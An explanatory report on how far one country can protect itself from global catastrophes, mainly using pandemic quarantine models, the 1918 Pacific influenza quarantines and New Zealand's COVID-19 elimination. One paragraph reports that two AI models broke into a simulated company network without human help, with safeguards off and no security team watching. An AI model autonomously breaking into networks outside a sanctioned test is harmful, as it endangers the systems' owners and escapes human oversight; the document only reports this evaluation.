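# Can One Country Protect Itself from a Global Catastrophe?

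## What it takes for one country to keep a global threat out

A new disease, self-spreading malicious software, a breakdown of world trade, or a cloud of volcanic dust that dims the sun can begin in one place and reach nearly every country. Researchers call the worst of these disasters global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill a large share of humanity. Governments would do best to prevent them together, but they often fail to, which raises the question of how far one country can protect itself when others do not cooperate.

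The relevant unit is a jurisdiction, the term researchers use for a territory with one government that can set its own border, health, network and supply rules. The term is slightly broader than "country" and includes Taiwan, although many states do not recognise it. Some useful evidence comes from parts of countries, such as Western Australia and the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which ran their own border controls during the COVID-19 pandemic.

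How a country can keep a global threat out depends heavily on how the threat travels. The virus that causes COVID-19 had to enter a country inside an infected traveller. A government that turned travellers away, or held them until they were no longer infectious, could keep everyone else free of the virus. In June 2020, PHCC, a New Zealand public health site, listed the Cook Islands, Samoa, Tonga and Vanuatu as places where the virus had never spread in the community.

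In October 2026, governments faced a threat that was already inside their countries. Researchers working with AI had found two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in, and that every PHP installation that answers web requests was at risk. The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, according to *The bug AI found* (MindLounge, 2026), so closing borders in 2026 could not have kept them out. Germany's digital ministry and France's interior ministry took some of their websites offline, as did authorities in several other European countries.

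In the PHP case, the attacker's request still had to reach the server as data. Unplugging the server blocks that request, but it also blocks every citizen who wants to use the site, so a ministry can keep the server offline for a day or two but not for a year.

### Carriers, and two ways to come to harm

A carrier is whatever a threat travels in, and four carriers cover nearly all the cases: people, data, goods and air.

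How well a country can keep a threat out depends on what carries it. People who may carry infections arrive through a limited number of airports, harbours and road crossings, and a government can quarantine them for two weeks. Malicious software and dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making a pathogen, travel as data. They cross a border in a fraction of a second, over the same cables that carry payments and hospital records, and nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy. Goods can carry pests, contamination or tampered electronics. Inspectors can check some shipments, but stopping all of them would soon cause shortages. Wind carries dust and radioactive fallout across borders, and no government can stop it. Migrating birds could bring influenza even to very remote islands, as Turchin and Green (2019) point out in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*.

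*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts risks in a similar way, by the vital system each one breaks, the mechanism that spreads it around the world, and the failure of prevention that let it happen. The spread mechanisms include air and water, human networks such as air travel and the internet, and "replicators", which are things that copy themselves. Replicators matter a good deal for border protection because a single copy of a virus or computer worm may be enough to cause the harm, while the damage from volcanic dust depends on how much drifts in.

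Many threats have more than one carrier. An engineered pathogen might cross one border as a design file, another as laboratory supplies and a third inside a passenger. A country that guards only its airports would not catch it until it arrived inside a passenger.

A country can also suffer badly from a threat that never reaches it. If a pandemic closes factories abroad, or a cyberattack shuts down foreign mines and power plants, imports stop. Countries far from the fighting faced this problem when the Strait of Hormuz closed during the Iran war of 2026. Keeping a threat out and coping with lost imports require different defences, since even a perfect quarantine does not supply diesel to a country that has run out. The two aims also conflict, because almost any barrier that keeps a threat out reduces trade and so causes some of the import loss.

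There is some evidence that governments weigh geography and trade when deciding whether to try to eliminate a virus. *The impact of government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic on GDP growth* reports that island countries were roughly 12 to 18 percentage points more likely than others to try to eliminate the virus, and that countries more open to trade were less likely to. New Zealand's trade was about 56% of its GDP and Switzerland's was about 120%, and the study suggests that New Zealand might have chosen differently if it were in the middle of Europe. The island effect is better supported than the trade effect, which is weak and disappears once the model includes a country's earlier experience with SARS, the related disease that broke out in 2003.

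### Five conditions for keeping a threat out

Five conditions help compare cases as different as a virus and a computer worm. The list is a working tool, and no established framework lists exactly these five.

1. The country can stop the carrier. Newfoundland and Labrador had only a few ports of entry to guard.
2. Warning comes before arrival. The Pacific islands that kept COVID-19 out could watch it spreading abroad before they shut their borders.
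3. The country can clear leaks. When an infected traveller slips through, health workers find the people that traveller infected before the outbreak outgrows them.
4. The country can live behind the barrier. A country that imports all its fuel can close its ports only for as long as its tanks last.
5. There is a way to end the isolation safely. Governments that delayed COVID-19 for 18 months or more could vaccinate people first, as Baker, Durrheim and colleagues (2023) explain in *COVID-19 and other pandemics require a coherent response strategy*.

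A country that fails one of these conditions may still benefit from delaying a threat that eventually gets in, and a country that cannot stop the carrier can still prepare for the damage. The conditions apply to the stronger claim that a country can keep a threat out for as long as it needs to.

The closest published parallel is Martignoni, Arino and Hurford (2024), in *Is SARS-CoV-2 elimination or mitigation best?* They ask whether ending all local spread of a disease is necessary to protect hospitals, whether it is feasible, and whether it is worth the cost. Their treatment of feasibility shows how the conditions depend on one another. A region that keeps stamping out outbreaks alternates between strict restrictions, while it clears a leak, and mild ones, until the next leak. The strategy is bearable only if the mild periods are long. They calculate the percentage of days under mild restrictions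 as

$$\frac{T_i - T_e}{T_i} \times 100, \qquad T_e = \frac{\ln(I_{start}/I_{end})}{\gamma(1-R_c)}$$

$T_i$ is the time between outbreaks, and $T_e$ is the time it takes to end one. $I_{start}$ is the number of people infected when strict restrictions begin, and $I_{end}$ is the number at which the government lifts them. $\gamma$ is the recovery rate. $R_c$, the reproduction number under restrictions, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The outbreak shrinks only if $R_c$ is below 1. If $T_e$ is longer than $T_i$, the mild share is zero.

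Take some invented but plausible numbers. Suppose people recover after ten days on average ($\gamma = 0.1$), restrictions push $R_c$ down to 0.5, and the government keeps them in place until one case is left. If it notices the outbreak at 100 infections, restrictions last about 92 days. If it notices at 10, they last 46. With a new outbreak every 300 days, people live under mild rules for 69% of the time in the slow case and 85% in the fast one. With a new outbreak every 60 days, the slow country never lifts its restrictions, and the fast one has mild rules for only 23% of the time. So a leaky border (condition 1) can make life behind it unbearable (condition 4), and quick detection only partly makes up for the leaks.

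Newfoundland and Labrador went ten months between its first COVID-19 outbreak and its second. The more transmissible Delta variant then caused several outbreaks within eight months. The province ended those outbreaks but could not end the spread of Omicron.

Martignoni and colleagues also clarify why several studies found that travel restrictions do little once a disease is spreading widely at home. Those studies describe places where the threat is already inside, so they don't show that barriers are useless for keeping a threat out. Where there are no local cases, border restrictions allow people to live fairly normally.

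### The strategies

Epidemiologists have fairly settled terms for how a jurisdiction can respond to a disease. Exclusion means keeping it from entering. Elimination means stopping spread inside the territory and ending each new outbreak, while the disease continues elsewhere. Eradication, by contrast, means zero cases worldwide, which humanity has achieved for smallpox and for rinderpest, a cattle disease. Suppression means allowing some spread but keeping it low enough for hospitals to cope, and mitigation means only lowering the peak in cases.

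Elimination needs a more precise definition than "no cases seen", because cases can go unseen in a country that does not test for them. PHCC's definition for New Zealand required enough testing and contact tracing to show that cases were absent. With that in place, 40 days without a community case left less than a 1% chance of undetected spread. Infected travellers in quarantine did not affect elimination status, which a country could lose and later regain.

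The same measure can serve different strategies. A lockdown for elimination is short and intense, and the government can lift it once spread has stopped. A lockdown for suppression has no such end point, because the virus is still circulating and cases rise again whenever the rules relax. Exclusion and elimination overlap more. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025), which compares 193 jurisdictions, treats them as one strategy because closed or tightly controlled borders may be the most critical part of both and have to last for the whole response.

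Three further strategies work on the country itself and apply to far more than disease. Hardening reduces the damage a threat does if it arrives; installing the PHP fix is hardening, and so is vaccination. Stockpiling covers a temporary loss of imports and is usefully measured in days of cover, the stock divided by daily use. Switzerland's communal bunkers hold about four and a half months of food, or some 135 days, according to *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015). Self-sufficiency means producing the good at home, and the self-sufficiency ratio is domestic production divided by domestic need. Unlike a stockpile, home production has no run-out date that officials can calculate in advance, but it may depend on imported fuel, fertiliser or spare parts, in which case a high ratio can mislead.

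### From bunkers to countries

Proposals to survive a global catastrophe in isolation predate COVID-19, and they began with places much smaller than countries. Between 2007 and 2014, Jason Matheny, Robin Hanson and Karim Jebari each proposed refuges stocked to survive a disaster that killed nearly everyone else. Matheny, drawing on Hanson, thought that as few as 100 permanent residents could significantly improve humanity's chances. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, listed what a good refuge would need, including isolation, self-sufficiency and a way to monitor the outside world so that the inhabitants know when to leave. Their ideal refuge was cut off from the Earth's surface altogether, underground, underwater or in space. Turchin and Green then examined islands as a cheaper "plan B" if prevention fails.

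Most of the five conditions have a counterpart in that list. Clearing leaks has none, probably because a bunker of 100 people is lost if its seal fails, whereas a country of millions will always have small leaks.

Beckstead doubted that purpose-built refuges would add much. He thought most proposed catastrophes would either kill everyone in a refuge or leave plenty of survivors outside. Submarine crews, existing shelters and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples also provide some of the same protection. The argument is strong if the goal is to save the species, but much weaker for a government trying to save its own population. A pandemic that does not threaten humanity's survival can still kill a great many people in one country, and national defence can help most against catastrophes of this kind.

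COVID-19 brought the idea of refuges into ordinary public health policy. Turchin and Green had thought the best island refuge would hold between 100 and 1,000 people, partly because a larger population is harder to govern and more likely to break quarantine. GCRI's *Pandemic Refuges*, a 2023 study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, found that China and Western Australia both served as refuges for the first two years of the pandemic, although China has over a billion people and busy land borders, and Western Australia is joined to the rest of its country by a thinly populated desert. Both had a centralised government, the capacity to isolate and a strong wish to do so, which suggests that being a small island helps but isn't essential. Island states still lead the rankings of possible refuges, and *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* puts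 Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. Neither China nor Western Australia remained a refuge. While the 2023 study was under review, Omicron was spreading in China and Western Australia decided to open its borders.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it reaches global scale, and being resilient enough to survive it. A country that cannot influence what happens in foreign laboratories has largely lost the ability to prevent a catastrophe, and its safety may depend on whichever government is least careful, which is known as the weakest-link problem. It has to rely on response and resilience, and AI makes both harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models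 had broken into its toughest simulated company network without human help, though with safeguards off and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, no security team watching. The quickest run cost about $50. Abilities that only the leading laboratories have at first tend to become cheap and widely available within a year or two. A country has that interval, called the adaptation buffer, to build defences, but replacing a power grid's control systems or building a vaccine factory takes much longer. AI may also make it easier to engineer a pathogen, as Boyd and colleagues warn. Defenders can use the same models, as the researchers who reported the PHP flaws did.

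## How much time a closed border buys

How long a border measure delays an epidemic depends mostly on how fast infections are growing abroad and what share of infected travellers still gets in. A short calculation using these two factors shows that stopping most infected travellers delays the epidemic surprisingly little.

### Partial closure

Suppose infections abroad grow exponentially, so that $A_0e^{rt}$ infected people would arrive on day $t$ if the border stayed open. Here $A_0$ is the number on the first day and $r$ is the daily growth rate. A border measure stops a fraction $c$ of them. The number who still get in is

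$$(1-c)\,A_0e^{rt} = A_0e^{r(t-D)}, \qquad D=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{1}{1-c}$$

The right-hand side is the original curve moved $D$ days later, so the country has much the same epidemic it would have had anyway, only later. If infections double every three days, $r$ is about 0.23 and the delays are as follows.

| Infected arrivals stopped | Delay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 days |
| 80% | 7 days |
| 90% | 10 days |
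| 99% | 20 days |
| 99.9% | 30 days |

For each extra ten days, the government has to stop nine out of ten of the infected travellers still getting through. The last of these are likely to be the hardest to refuse, such as returning citizens and cargo ship crews.

Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues (2006), in *Strategies for mitigating an influenza pandemic*, give the same argument in words. Cutting visitors tenfold delays the disease by about as long as infections abroad take to grow tenfold, which was 12.5 days in their model. They also simulated an influenza pandemic in the United States person by person, with households, schools and workplaces. Stopping 90%, 99% or 99.9% of imported infections delayed the peak by 1.5, 3 or 6 weeks. With their growth rate, the formula gives 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4 weeks, which is close for such a simple formula.

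A six-week delay is useful if a country is ready to use it. In the faster-spreading version of the simulated pandemic, the American peak came less than four months after the disease first appeared anywhere in the world. A campaign vaccinating 1% of the population a day would have had to begin within two months of that first appearance to make much difference, and no manufacturer in 2006 could have produced a new vaccine that quickly. A stockpiled vaccine would have helped, even if it was poorly matched to the virus.

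Other models from the period reached similar conclusions. In *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, Cooper, Pitman and colleagues (2006) found that restricting air travel would usually achieve little unless nearly all of it stopped very soon. The 2009 influenza pandemic supported this finding. Air traffic to and from Mexico, where the outbreak was first noticed, fell by about 40%, according to *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread*, but the virus still spread worldwide. If cases double every three days, a 40% cut in travel delays the virus's arrival by about two days.

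*Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a review of the evidence on travel measures, includes a study in which a 27% fall in international flights coincided with a two-week delay in the peak of influenza deaths. The formula would give a delay of only a day or two. Influenza seasons vary in timing for many reasons, so this one case isn't strong evidence against the formula, but the models have had few real tests.

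The formula underestimates the delay from very deep cuts in travel. In one simulation covered by the same review, a 90% restriction delayed the first exported case by about 12 days on average and a 99% restriction by about 132 days, whereas under the formula the second delay would be only twice the first. The likely reason is that the formula assumes infections abroad keep growing until they make up for any cut, while real epidemics end. If so few people travel that no infected traveller arrives before then, the country escapes altogether.

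Very few places have so little traffic that closing the border is likely to keep a pandemic out. *Small islands and pandemic influenza* (Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues, 2009) calculates the chance of escape for 17 Pacific island countries and territories, assuming a single wave lasting less than a year and a 99% cut in arrivals. Even with a fairly mild reproduction number of 1.5, only six were more likely than not to escape. Tuvalu, which normally had 1,130 arrivals a year, had a 98% chance, while Fiji, with nearly 600,000, had less than 1%. To have an even chance, an island could admit no more than 380 people during the whole pandemic, or 115 if the reproduction number was 3. Turning away visibly sick travellers helped only a little, because nearly three quarters of infected arrivals had no symptoms.

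### Leaks through quarantine

Cutting travel alone could not have held COVID-19 off for 18 months. With a three-day doubling time, even a three-month delay would have required admitting fewer than one infected traveller in a billion. The countries that held it off for 18 months relied on quarantining the people they admitted and ending the outbreaks that got past quarantine.

Over a period that long, infections abroad rise and fall but do not keep doubling, so it makes more sense to ask how many infections get past quarantine in a year:

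$$\text{expected leaks} = \text{arrivals} \times \text{share infected} \times \text{chance that quarantine fails}$$

Suppose a country admits 10,000 people a month, 0.5% of them are infected, and quarantine fails for 0.5% of those. In a year 120,000 people arrive, 600 of them infected, and the country should expect three leaks. If leaks happen independently, the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-3}$, or 95%. If quarantine fails a tenth as often, the expected number of leaks falls to 0.3 a year and the chance of at least one falls to 26%. Over five years, the better system still has a 78% chance of leaking at least once.

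The failure rate in this example is realistic. *Failures of quarantine systems for preventing COVID‐19 outbreaks* (Grout, Katar and colleagues, 2021) found about six failures per 1,000 infected travellers in Australia and New Zealand. Because the three terms multiply, a government can also get its tenfold improvement by admitting a tenth as many people, or by testing travellers before they fly so that fewer arrive infected.

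How well quarantine needs to work depends on the country's strategy. *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals* points out that intercepting 95% of imported infections would be a good result for a country that already has an epidemic. But in the example above, that rate would let through 30 infections a year, which a country trying to stay free of the disease could hardly keep up with.

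How long border controls keep a virus out also depends heavily on luck. *Estimating the impact of control measures to prevent outbreaks of COVID-19* simulates one flight a day to a virus-free New Zealand from an Australia with a growing outbreak. With no precautions except masks on board, the median time to an outbreak was 0.2 years. With a test before departure and 14 days of quarantine, the median was 4.9 years, but the range was 66 days to 26 years. A government that has gone two years without an outbreak may therefore have a good system or may just have been lucky.

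### Clearing a leak

Many infected people who get through a closed border don't start an outbreak, because they infect nobody, or infect one person who infects nobody else. Consider a simple model where people infect others at a steady rate until they recover, and recovery comes at random. If each infected person infects $R$ others on average, and $R$ is above 1, a chain of infections that starts with one person dies out with probability $1/R$. That is two chances in three when $R$ is 1.5 and one in three when $R$ is 3. Real chains are often more likely to die out, because for many diseases a few people cause most of the infections.

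The COVID-19 evidence on how often an introduction leads to further spread is rough. Grout and colleagues cite genetic data from early in New Zealand's epidemic in which only 19% of introductions led to more than one further case. *COVID-19 in low-tolerance border quarantine systems* (Zachreson, Shearer and colleagues, 2022) counts 14 quarantine breaches in Australia over a year, nine of which led to further spread. The true share is probably lower, because a breach that infects nobody is easy to miss.

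Even so, a country with three leaks a year and an $R$ of 1.5 should expect about one real outbreak a year, and it has to end each of them. It can do so only by pushing $R$ below 1. If 100 people are infected and each infects $R$ others, the eventual total is

$$100\,(1+R+R^2+\dots)=\frac{100}{1-R} \qquad \text{for } R<1$$

With $R$ at 0.5 the outbreak ends after about 200 infections, and with $R$ at 0.9 after about 1,000. With $R$ at 1.1 it keeps growing until immunity or a change in people's behaviour stops it. To bring $R$ below 1, health workers and the public must prevent more than $1-1/R$ of the infections that would otherwise happen. That means more than a third when $R$ starts at 1.5, and more than two thirds when it starts at 3.

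Several island governments did this in early 2020. *Phylodynamics reveals the role of human travel and contact tracing* estimates from genetic data that $R$ was between 1 and 1.4 at first in New Zealand, Australia, Iceland and Taiwan, then fell below 1 as people moved around less. The drop did not last once the danger seemed to have passed. By early June 2020 most Australian states had few or no local cases, and *A modelling approach to estimate the transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2* estimates that Australians were mixing freely enough that a leak could have spread. When elimination lets people return to normal life, $R$ rises back above 1, and the country must push it down again each time a new leak spreads.

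How quickly health workers must act depends on the disease. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* (2006), a World Health Organization review, contrasts influenza with SARS. People with SARS were most infectious in their second week of illness, so doctors had time to isolate them. People with influenza are most infectious in the first days of illness, and each round of infection takes only two to four days.

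### The quarantines of 1918–19

In late 1918, a severe influenza pandemic was spreading across the South Pacific by ship, and the islands' governments responded very differently. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared 11 of these jurisdictions. It defined a quarantine as strict if officials monitored everyone on board a ship for at least a day before letting anyone ashore. The disease arrived late in all four jurisdictions that met this standard. The death rates below come from the paper.

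| Jurisdiction | Border measure | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, in Australian ports | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None systematic | October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | November 1918 | 52 |
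| Tahiti | Partial | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | November 1918 | 220 |

Partial quarantine meant releasing passengers who had no symptoms, and it failed in both places that tried it.

The two Samoas are only about 50 km apart, and families on both sides visited each other often. On 7 November 1918 the steamer *Talune* reached Western Samoa from Auckland, and officials let its sick passengers ashore. According to NZHistory's *Influenza in Samoa*, about 8,500 people died, or 22% of the population.

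An infected ship, the *Sonoma*, had reached American Samoa from San Francisco four days earlier, after 14 cases and a death on board. According to *Paradise Locked* (McLane, 2013), John Poyer, the US naval officer who ran the territory, had read about the pandemic in the newspapers and ordered a quarantine without waiting for Washington. Poyer's staff isolated the two people who were still ill, held passengers bound for Western Samoa for five days, and kept everyone else on the ship. Later that month, he closed the territory to boats from Western Samoa, and Samoan chiefs organised patrols to turn back anyone trying to land on a quiet beach.

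Every term in the leak formula was low. About 60 ships a year came from overseas, all to one harbour, and the patrols covered the coast that the navy had too few people to watch. McLane doubts that anyone but Samoans could have stopped other Samoans from sailing between the islands.

Australia had far more traffic. *Public Health in a Federation* (Holbrook, 2022) reports that by April 1919 the country's quarantine service had detained 228 vessels carrying 55,147 passengers and 18,697 crew. The World Health Organization review counts 2,795 influenza patients on 79 infected ships. At the 0.5% failure rate in the example above, that many patients would have produced about 14 leaks. The review found no direct evidence that the disease escaped from any ship, although some officers and soldiers hid their illness to avoid a long detention. Slow travel must have helped, because many shipboard outbreaks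 had time to run their course at sea. Quarantine did less for the people on board. *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* (Alahakoon, Taylor and McCaw, 2023) estimates that taking people off the troopship *Medic*, which had 313 infections on its voyage, prevented about 18 more, and that doing the same on the *Boonah* made almost no difference.

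Australia's closed border delayed influenza by about three months, but the country then failed to eliminate the outbreak that followed. On 22 January 1919 the superintendent of a Melbourne hospital told the press he had 27 cases, and a day later he had 40. On 26 January the state's chief health officer still maintained that this was not the disease that had struck New Zealand. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about fivefold during a week of dispute over the diagnosis. Soldiers carried the infection to New South Wales by train, and police checkpoints on roads and railways did not noticeably slow it. Tasmania, an island, began its own quarantine on 27 January and kept influenza out until August.

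The gap in death rates probably exaggerates what quarantine achieved. Western Samoa also ran short of food and medical care, and its New Zealand administrator ignored an offer of doctors and nurses from American Samoa. McLeod and colleagues could not adjust for poverty, crowding or earlier immunity. They are also unsure why influenza killed so few people in the places it reached late. The virus may have become milder by then, in which case delay saved lives even where nobody used the time to prepare, but a future government can't count on a virus becoming milder.

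### Faster threats, and threats already inside

The delay formula implies that stopping 99.9% of a threat delays it by about ten doubling times, whatever is growing. That is a month for a disease that doubles every three days, but only an hour and forty minutes for a computer worm that doubles every ten minutes. A network operator would therefore need to have planned the disconnection in advance and be able to carry it out almost at once. Clearing infected machines would have to be similarly fast, because a team that took a day to trace them would probably find that the worm had already reached every machine it could.

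When a threat is already inside a country, even a perfectly closed border gains almost no time. Ten unnoticed infections that double every three days become more than 10,000 in a month, even with no further arrivals. According to *Back to the Future*, most of the countries that quarantined ships in 1918 failed because the infection was already inside or because infected people without symptoms got through. An engineered pathogen that spread for weeks before anyone became seriously ill could put every country in the same position at once. A government would then have to push $R$ below 1 across the whole country. Closing the border would still help, because visitors would otherwise keep reintroducing the infection while health workers were trying to end it, as Ferguson and colleagues warn.

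## New Zealand's elimination of COVID-19

In March 2020 New Zealand closed its border and told nearly everyone in the country to stay at home. The virus was already spreading there, so the government set out to eliminate it rather than exclude it, and had succeeded by May. For most of the next 15 months New Zealanders went to work, school and crowded events with little or no virus around them. Elimination ended in late 2021, after a more transmissible variant got in and as most adults were getting vaccinated.

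### Border, quarantine and tracing

From 20 March, only citizens, permanent residents and people with an exemption could enter the country, according to *Genomic Evidence of In-Flight Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Despite Predeparture Testing*. A national lockdown began a few days later. The government used four alert levels to set restrictions. Level 4 was the strictest, level 3 still kept most people at home, and level 1 allowed nearly normal life apart from border restrictions.

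From 9 April, nearly everyone who arrived had to spend 14 days in government-managed quarantine in converted hotels. Staff tested them on days 3 and 12, and the government later added tests before departure and on arrival. In June 2020 two travellers who had left quarantine early to attend a funeral tested positive. They hadn't infected anyone, but the government put the Defence Force in charge of the hotels and ended most early releases.

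By October 2020, staff had found 215 infections among 62,698 arrivals, or 0.34%. In the figures Grout and colleagues collected, the share was 0.66% over the year to June 2021, as the pandemic worsened abroad. Under the leak formula, the higher share roughly doubles the expected number of leaks for the same number of arrivals.

When someone in the community tested positive, health workers traced that person's contacts while a laboratory sequenced the virus's genome. The virus picks up small mutations as it spreads, so two people whose viruses have almost identical genomes probably belong to the same chain of infection. Douglas, Geoghegan and colleagues (2021) report in *Real-Time Genomics for Tracking Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Border Incursions* that a complete genome was typically ready within 12 hours of a positive test.

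That speed helped officials decide whether a case belonged to a known chain of transmission or was a sign of wider, undetected spread. In November 2020 an Auckland shop worker tested positive. The only apparent link to a known case was that the shop was about 50 metres from somewhere an infected Defence Force member had been. The genomes of the two virus samples matched, so the government asked people to avoid the city centre for about three days and kept the alert level unchanged.

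Douglas and colleagues count 13 community outbreaks between June 2020 and April 2021, with 225 cases and three deaths. In five of them, investigators found no onward community spread. Seven outbreaks started in quarantine hotels, three with airline workers and one on a cargo ship. Nobody found the source of the other two, and both led to lockdowns in Auckland. The larger of these was detected on 11 August 2020 among workers at a cold store, after 102 days without a known community case. It grew to 179 cases, and some restrictions lasted until 7 October.

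### Failures in quarantine

Grout and colleagues' figure of about six quarantine failures per 1,000 infected travellers combines data from New Zealand and Australia, whose rates differed. New Zealand had ten failures among 955 infected travellers, or 10.5 per 1,000 (95% interval 4.0 to 17). Australia had 22 among 4,251, or 5.2 per 1,000 (3.0 to 7.3). With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance. New Zealand may also have detected a larger share of its failures, because it had been testing border workers for longer.

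Most of the 32 failures did little harm, but nine led to lockdowns, and one, in the Australian state of Victoria, started an outbreak that killed more than 800 people. A government can't tell on the first day how much harm a failure will do, so some of these lockdowns began when officials knew of only a handful of cases.

Grout and colleagues recommended moving quarantine out of city hotels, and cited Howard Springs, a former workers' camp near Darwin that had no quarantine failures. That record is fairly weak evidence, because the whole Northern Territory, including the camp, received only 153 infected travellers. At Australia's average failure rate, the territory would have had about a 45% chance of having no failures. The way the virus spread through hotels is a better argument for separate cabins in the open air.

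*Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 during Border Quarantine* (Eichler, Thornley and colleagues, 2021) traced one such leak person by person. On 27 August 2020 a chartered flight from India brought 149 returnees to Christchurch. One passenger, who had sat within two rows of two infected people, probably caught the virus on the journey. An adult and an infant were staying in the next hotel room. Security cameras showed that the passenger and these neighbours were never outside their rooms at the same time. But on day 12 staff tested people in their doorways, and only 50 seconds passed between the passenger's door closing and the neighbours' door opening. The investigators think the adult breathed in virus lingering in the unventilated corridor and then infected the child.

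Both neighbours tested negative and left after 14 days. On a domestic flight to Auckland, where everyone wore a mask, they sat directly behind another returnee who had also tested negative twice. That person developed symptoms four days later. Three members of the travellers' households also caught the virus, and none of the three had recently been abroad.

A 14-day quarantine works well if travellers catch the virus before they arrive. Someone who catches it on day 12 of quarantine may still test negative and feel well on day 14. In this case, the doorway test probably helped to spread the virus.

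The Delta variant later spread across a corridor too. *Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Delta Variant within Tightly Monitored Isolation Facility* (Fox-Lewis, Williamson et al., 2022) describes a site that held travellers who had tested positive, along with their companions. In July 2021, a person travelling alone apparently infected three members of a group whose rooms were more than two metres away.

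### Delta and the way out

In April 2021 New Zealand opened quarantine-free travel with Australia, which had also kept cases close to zero. New Zealand suspended it in July as Delta spread in Australia. On 17 August officials found Delta in Auckland, and the whole country went into lockdown at 23:59 that day, as Long records in *Reactions and Attitudes Towards the August 2021 Snap Lockdown*.

The rest of the country left lockdown within weeks, but Auckland never quite got back to zero cases. In October the government announced that it would move away from elimination, and it turned to suppression while people got vaccinated.

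A lockdown strategy that had worked several times could fail against a more transmissible variant. Suppose a strict lockdown prevents three quarters of infections. It cuts an $R$ of 3 to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. If a variant is twice as transmissible, the same lockdown cuts an $R$ of 6 only to 1.5, and the outbreak keeps growing. To end it, people would have to prevent more than five sixths of infections for weeks. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the second report of the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned, lists both more transmissible variants and fatigue with restrictions among the reasons elimination became so much harder.

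Vaccines gave the government another option, but New Zealand made none. It relied mainly on the vaccine developed by BioNTech in Germany and Pfizer in the United States, which border workers began receiving in February 2021. In mid-June the country was giving 0.31 doses per 100 people a day. At that rate, giving everyone two doses would have taken about 21 months. The pace then rose sharply, and in the year to February 2022 health workers gave more than 10 million doses, about two for each resident.

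The Omicron variant became established in January 2022. By then most people had some protection, and the government went ahead with opening the border in stages between February and the end of July. It lifted most remaining restrictions in September.

New Zealand therefore met the fifth condition, a safe way to end the isolation, with a vaccine that other countries had invented and manufactured. Elimination gave it about 18 months to wait for that vaccine. If none had arrived, the government would eventually have had to choose between keeping the border closed indefinitely and allowing an epidemic among people with almost no immunity. Doctors would have had better treatments by then than in March 2020, but elimination might only have delayed most of the deaths.

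### The dispute over excess deaths

New Zealand recorded 26 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 26 in 2021. These counts can miss people who died without being tested, and they don't include deaths that the restrictions caused or prevented. So researchers also estimate excess mortality, the difference between the number of deaths from all causes and the number expected without the pandemic. Researchers agree on how many people died but disagree on how many deaths to expect.

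Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2024), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, projected death rates from 2014–19 by age and sex. They estimated 1,040 excess deaths in 2020–23, with a 95% interval from 1,134 fewer deaths than expected to 2,927 more. About 2,300 fewer people than expected died in 2020, and about 650 fewer in 2021, probably because the pandemic measures also suppressed influenza and other respiratory infections. There were about 2,700 excess deaths in 2022 and 1,200 in 2023. These excess deaths closely matched recorded COVID-19 deaths in number, timing and age. The timing is also evidence against vaccines as the cause, since most doses were given when deaths were below or close to the expected number.

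In December 2025, Plank and colleagues (2025) replaced that estimate with 2,849 excess deaths (705 to 4,712), or 2.0% more than expected. New census data had shown that the population was smaller than statisticians had thought, especially among people over 90, so the model now predicted fewer deaths, while the number of actual deaths stayed the same.

Plank and colleagues say they can now be confident that there were some excess deaths, but this conclusion depends on which years they use as a baseline. They tried seven baselines, all ending in 2019. The central estimates ranged from 316 fewer deaths than expected to 4,073 more, and for three of the baselines the interval included zero.

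A study in *The Lancet* by Kung and colleagues found a much higher figure, about 660 excess deaths per million people, but it covers only 2022, the year Omicron spread widely. MRINZ's *Long-term mortality study highlights effectiveness of New Zealand COVID-19 public health measures* reports that the same study found about 440 fewer deaths per million than usual in 2020 and a roughly normal number in 2021. The total over the three years was about 215 excess deaths per million.

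Researchers disagree more sharply about how to account for migration. Before the pandemic, New Zealand's population was growing by nearly 2% a year, and the number of deaths was rising too. A widely quoted international series calculates expected deaths by extending that upward trend. But population growth almost stopped when the border closed. An economist writing in New Zealand Economic Papers in 2024 objected that the series therefore counted the expected deaths of people who had never arrived. After adjusting for total population, he estimated that deaths through 2022 were about 4% above expected, or roughly 4,000 extra deaths.

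He was right that a simple trend line can mislead when population growth changes suddenly. Plank and colleagues reply that the missing migrants were mostly young. People over 65 make up only about 15% of the population but about 80% of deaths, and the number of people in that age group kept growing much as before.

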